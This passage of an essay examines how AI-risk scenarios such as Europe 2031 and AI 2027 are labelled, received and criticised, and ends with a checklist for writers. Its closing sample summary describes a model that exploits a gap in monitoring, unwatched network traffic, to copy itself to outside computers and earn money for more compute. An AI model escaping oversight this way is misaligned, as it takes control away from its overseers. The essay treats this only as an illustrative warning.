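Michael O'Rourke, a market strategist, told Bloomberg that "a literal work of fiction" had sent the market into a tailspin. But investors could have reacted this way without mistaking the scenario for fact. If DoorDash would lose half its value in the scenario, a 5% fall makes sense for investors who raise their estimate of the scenario's probability by 10 percentage points (0.10 × 50% = 5%). That is a big change to make because of a thought exercise, but investors who had read the label could still have made it. Readers can learn from a label how sure the writer is, and they may still find the story more convincing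 than the writer does.

Specific claims at least gave critics something to attack. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal within four days, though the shares had already moved by then. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises the rebuttal as a charge of ignoring basic macroeconomics.

### A warning that became a prophecy

*Europe 2031*, by Daan Juijn, Alex Petropoulos and others, was published in mid-June 2026. It is nearly 20,000 words long and follows a European Commission official and a start-up founder as Europe falls behind in AI. In the last chapter, Washington threatens to cut off Europe's computing power unless the US gets control of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make advanced chips. The writers say that the storyline "is not meant to be a prediction" and that exact dates and events are not the point.

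Headline writers ignored this. The Italian trade magazine Digitalic called the scenario "the prophecy" (*la profezia*) in *Europa 2031* (2026), and the Japanese magazine FACTA called it a "book of prophecy" in *「座して死を待つか」／欧州AI敗戦の予言書「Europe2031」の衝撃* (2026).

The scenario reached its intended audience quickly. *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that people in Brussels technology circles were talking about it within two weeks. Pearl cites a Guardian report that members of the European Parliament had read it and that it had informed unofficial British–German diplomatic talks. ARY News' *Europe's viral doomsday scenario explained* quotes one member, Nicolás Casares of Spain, discussing it by name. These reports don't show that the scenario changed any policy.

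Two days after its release, the American government demanded that Anthropic keep its latest Fable model from foreigners. In the story, Europe first loses access to a frontier model in 2029. Schaefer took the episode as a sign that events were moving faster than the scenario. The match is striking, but when a scenario is labelled "not a prediction", readers will credit the writers for what they get right, while the writers can use the label to excuse whatever they get wrong. Writers who use the label could avoid this by listing the few claims they would accept being judged on.

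Labelling a scenario "not a prediction" also leaves readers to guess what it is. *Europe 2031* is an argument for action, and its writers say they want to shake the continent into acting. They recommend deregulating data-centre construction and working with American companies to build more in Europe. With a label such as "a warning, with our recommendations", readers would have known to judge the recommendations as well as the plot. Critics did so anyway. Zach Meyers, of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, said that relying on American partners would create a false sense of security. Others complained that the story ignored AI safety. The writers do discuss it, and even mention human extinction, but in the FAQ, where few people who had only heard about the story would look.

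### The case against viral scenarios

Pearl wrote a book of hypothetical scenarios and told readers not to base decisions on it. Readers still said it had scared them, and some asked for advice. Pearl concludes that readers will treat scenarios as predictions however frank the writer is, and that the influence of these texts is bad for the world. This is one writer's experience, but the headlines about *Europe 2031* support it.

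Pearl's claim that speculative writers always start from an apocalypse and work backwards is less convincing, because the *AI 2027* team reached its first ending by working forwards. But readers can't tell from the finished text which way a story was written, so writers who worked forwards should say so. Pearl also concedes that stories can clear up confused thinking when people talk about an outcome without considering what it would take to get there, which is close to the reason Lifland gave for writing *AI 2027*.

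In October 2026, Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, which they expected within 6 to 12 months. In *The Day After 2*, Sean Lawson (2026), who writes about technology and security, criticises this as a repeat of a thirty-year pattern in American cybersecurity policy, in which experts imagine a disaster, officials and companies rehearse it, and journalists treat the rehearsal as evidence of the threat. One example is a 1996 study by the research organisation RAND that imagined Iran launching devastating cyberattacks. In the real war with Iran, Lawson writes, cyberattacks have been the least effective of Iran's responses.

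A war game that didn't come true may still have been worth playing, and Lawson agrees that planning matters. Such exercises may have contributed to some of the defences built since 1996. But scenarios can also lead to circular reasoning. If a scenario alarms an expert and a newspaper reports the alarm, a reader may count the scenario and the alarm as two pieces of evidence, when the only evidence is whatever supported the scenario. Writers can help readers avoid this mistake by separating what has happened, such as the Hugging Face incident, from what they have imagined.

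Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a related criticism of academic work in *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI in the journal *AI and Ethics*. Almost none of the papers discussed the conditions that their futures depend on, such as chips, investment and politics. Many offered probabilities, which Bareis and colleagues think make the claims seem precise and the people giving them seem like experts. They also argue that attention is limited, so a dramatic future takes it from present harms, which may be true, though a review of papers can't measure this effect.

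Their search ended in September 2024 and covered only indexed papers, so it excluded *AI 2027* and most other scenarios of either format. A detailed failure story covers background conditions better than the papers they describe. *AI 2027* includes datacentres, chip controls and the theft of a model's weights, all of which a parable has to leave out. Their advice to start from strong premises tied to present facts suits long scenarios well. A parable has to rely on the page of real evidence after it to supply those premises.

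The best answer to all these critics comes from the *AI 2027* team, who argue that concrete predictions let everyone check years later who was right. A vague claim such as "AI could disrupt society" can never be proved wrong. The team has since graded its own story twice, including the parts that did badly. Only writers who let their predictions be graded can use this defence. Citrini wrote that some of its scenarios certainly wouldn't materialise but didn't say which, so readers can't grade them. Grading also comes too late to protect readers who act on a scenario in the first week after publication.

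### When it is fair to use a format because it persuades

Ward's study found that stories about a single victim raise concern about AI more than statistics do, and her team suggested such stories to people who want to raise concern. They contrasted these stories with a well-known puzzle about asking an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell, which most people would struggle to find frightening. A commenter objected that the strawberry was meant to explain a technical problem, not to worry anyone, and argued that concern is a good proxy if you are sure people have understood something true, but a bad target otherwise. One of the researchers accepted the point about the strawberry. The team had also declined to judge whether raising concern is good, and said that vivid stories can go too far, as the television series *Chernobyl* may have done with nuclear power.

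The commenter is right, partly for a practical reason. A reader frightened by a genie tale may demand clearer instructions for AI systems, which would do nothing about inner misalignment. Suppose one draft raises concern in 40 of 100 readers, 15 of whom can explain the mechanism, and another raises concern in 30 of 100, 25 of whom can explain it. The second draft is better, but a campaign that measures only concern would publish the first.

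A fair test of a format is whether the writer could tell readers why they chose it without spoiling its effect. "We wrote a story because more people finish one" passes, as does the explanation in *Europe 2031* that reading about AI's impact in the abstract is different from feeling it "in your bones". "We made it long because absorbed readers argue less" fails, because the tactic works only on readers who don't know about it. Following one victim is fair if that person's harm is typical of what the core claim predicts, but not if the writer picked a very unusual case because it was more upsetting.

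Being candid about a story's limits isn't quite enough, because a story still has some influence on people who know it doesn't apply. The writer should also print the strongest objection to the core claim where the story's readers will see it. If test readers stop worrying as soon as they read the objection, the story worried them only because they hadn't heard it before.

A writer who is willing to mislead people about extinction has to be right about the risk, right about the remedy and confident that nobody will find out. Being wrong about any of these does more harm when the stakes are higher. That is a reason to take this care, though some writers will find it too fussy when everyone's life may be at stake.

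### Before publishing

1. Write a status label that says what the text is: a forecast, a warning, a planning exercise, a recommendation or a parable. Put it in the subtitle, on every image and, for a very short text, in the first sentence. Say who paid for the work and whether any writer stands to gain, for instance by holding shares in a company the story names. *Europe 2031* does the first of these well, with a statement that a foundation gave limited funding and the AI industry gave none.

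2. State the probability of the core claim, with a deadline and a sentence on where the number comes from. If the writers disagree, give the range. Add that the exact story is far less likely. Someone who writes a parable to teach a mechanism may have no estimate, and should say that instead of inventing one.

3. Include an alternative ending that follows from a decision somebody in the story could have made differently. Tell readers whether it is as likely as the first ending. A parable may have room for only one sentence, such as what the innkeeper could have tested before he left.

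4. Keep a dated change log, linked from the top. Each entry should give the old wording, the new wording and whether the core claim still holds. Put corrections next to the passages they correct. Avoid web addresses and file names that state a claim, because they are awkward to change later.

5. Publish a short version on the same day, before somebody else writes one. It should contain the label, the core claim, the probability and both endings. Ask a person who has read only that version to describe the scenario to a friend, and fix whatever goes missing.

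For the draft about the model that copies itself out of a data centre, the short version might read as follows, with an invented probability:

> This story is a warning about a gap in how AI companies watch their models. A company checks what its model writes but not what the model sends over the network. The model copies itself to outside computers and earns money to rent more before anyone notices. We think there is roughly a 15% chance that, by 2035, a model escapes through a gap like this and nobody can shut it down. The details are only examples. In the other ending, which we think is more likely, an engineer checks the network traffic in time.
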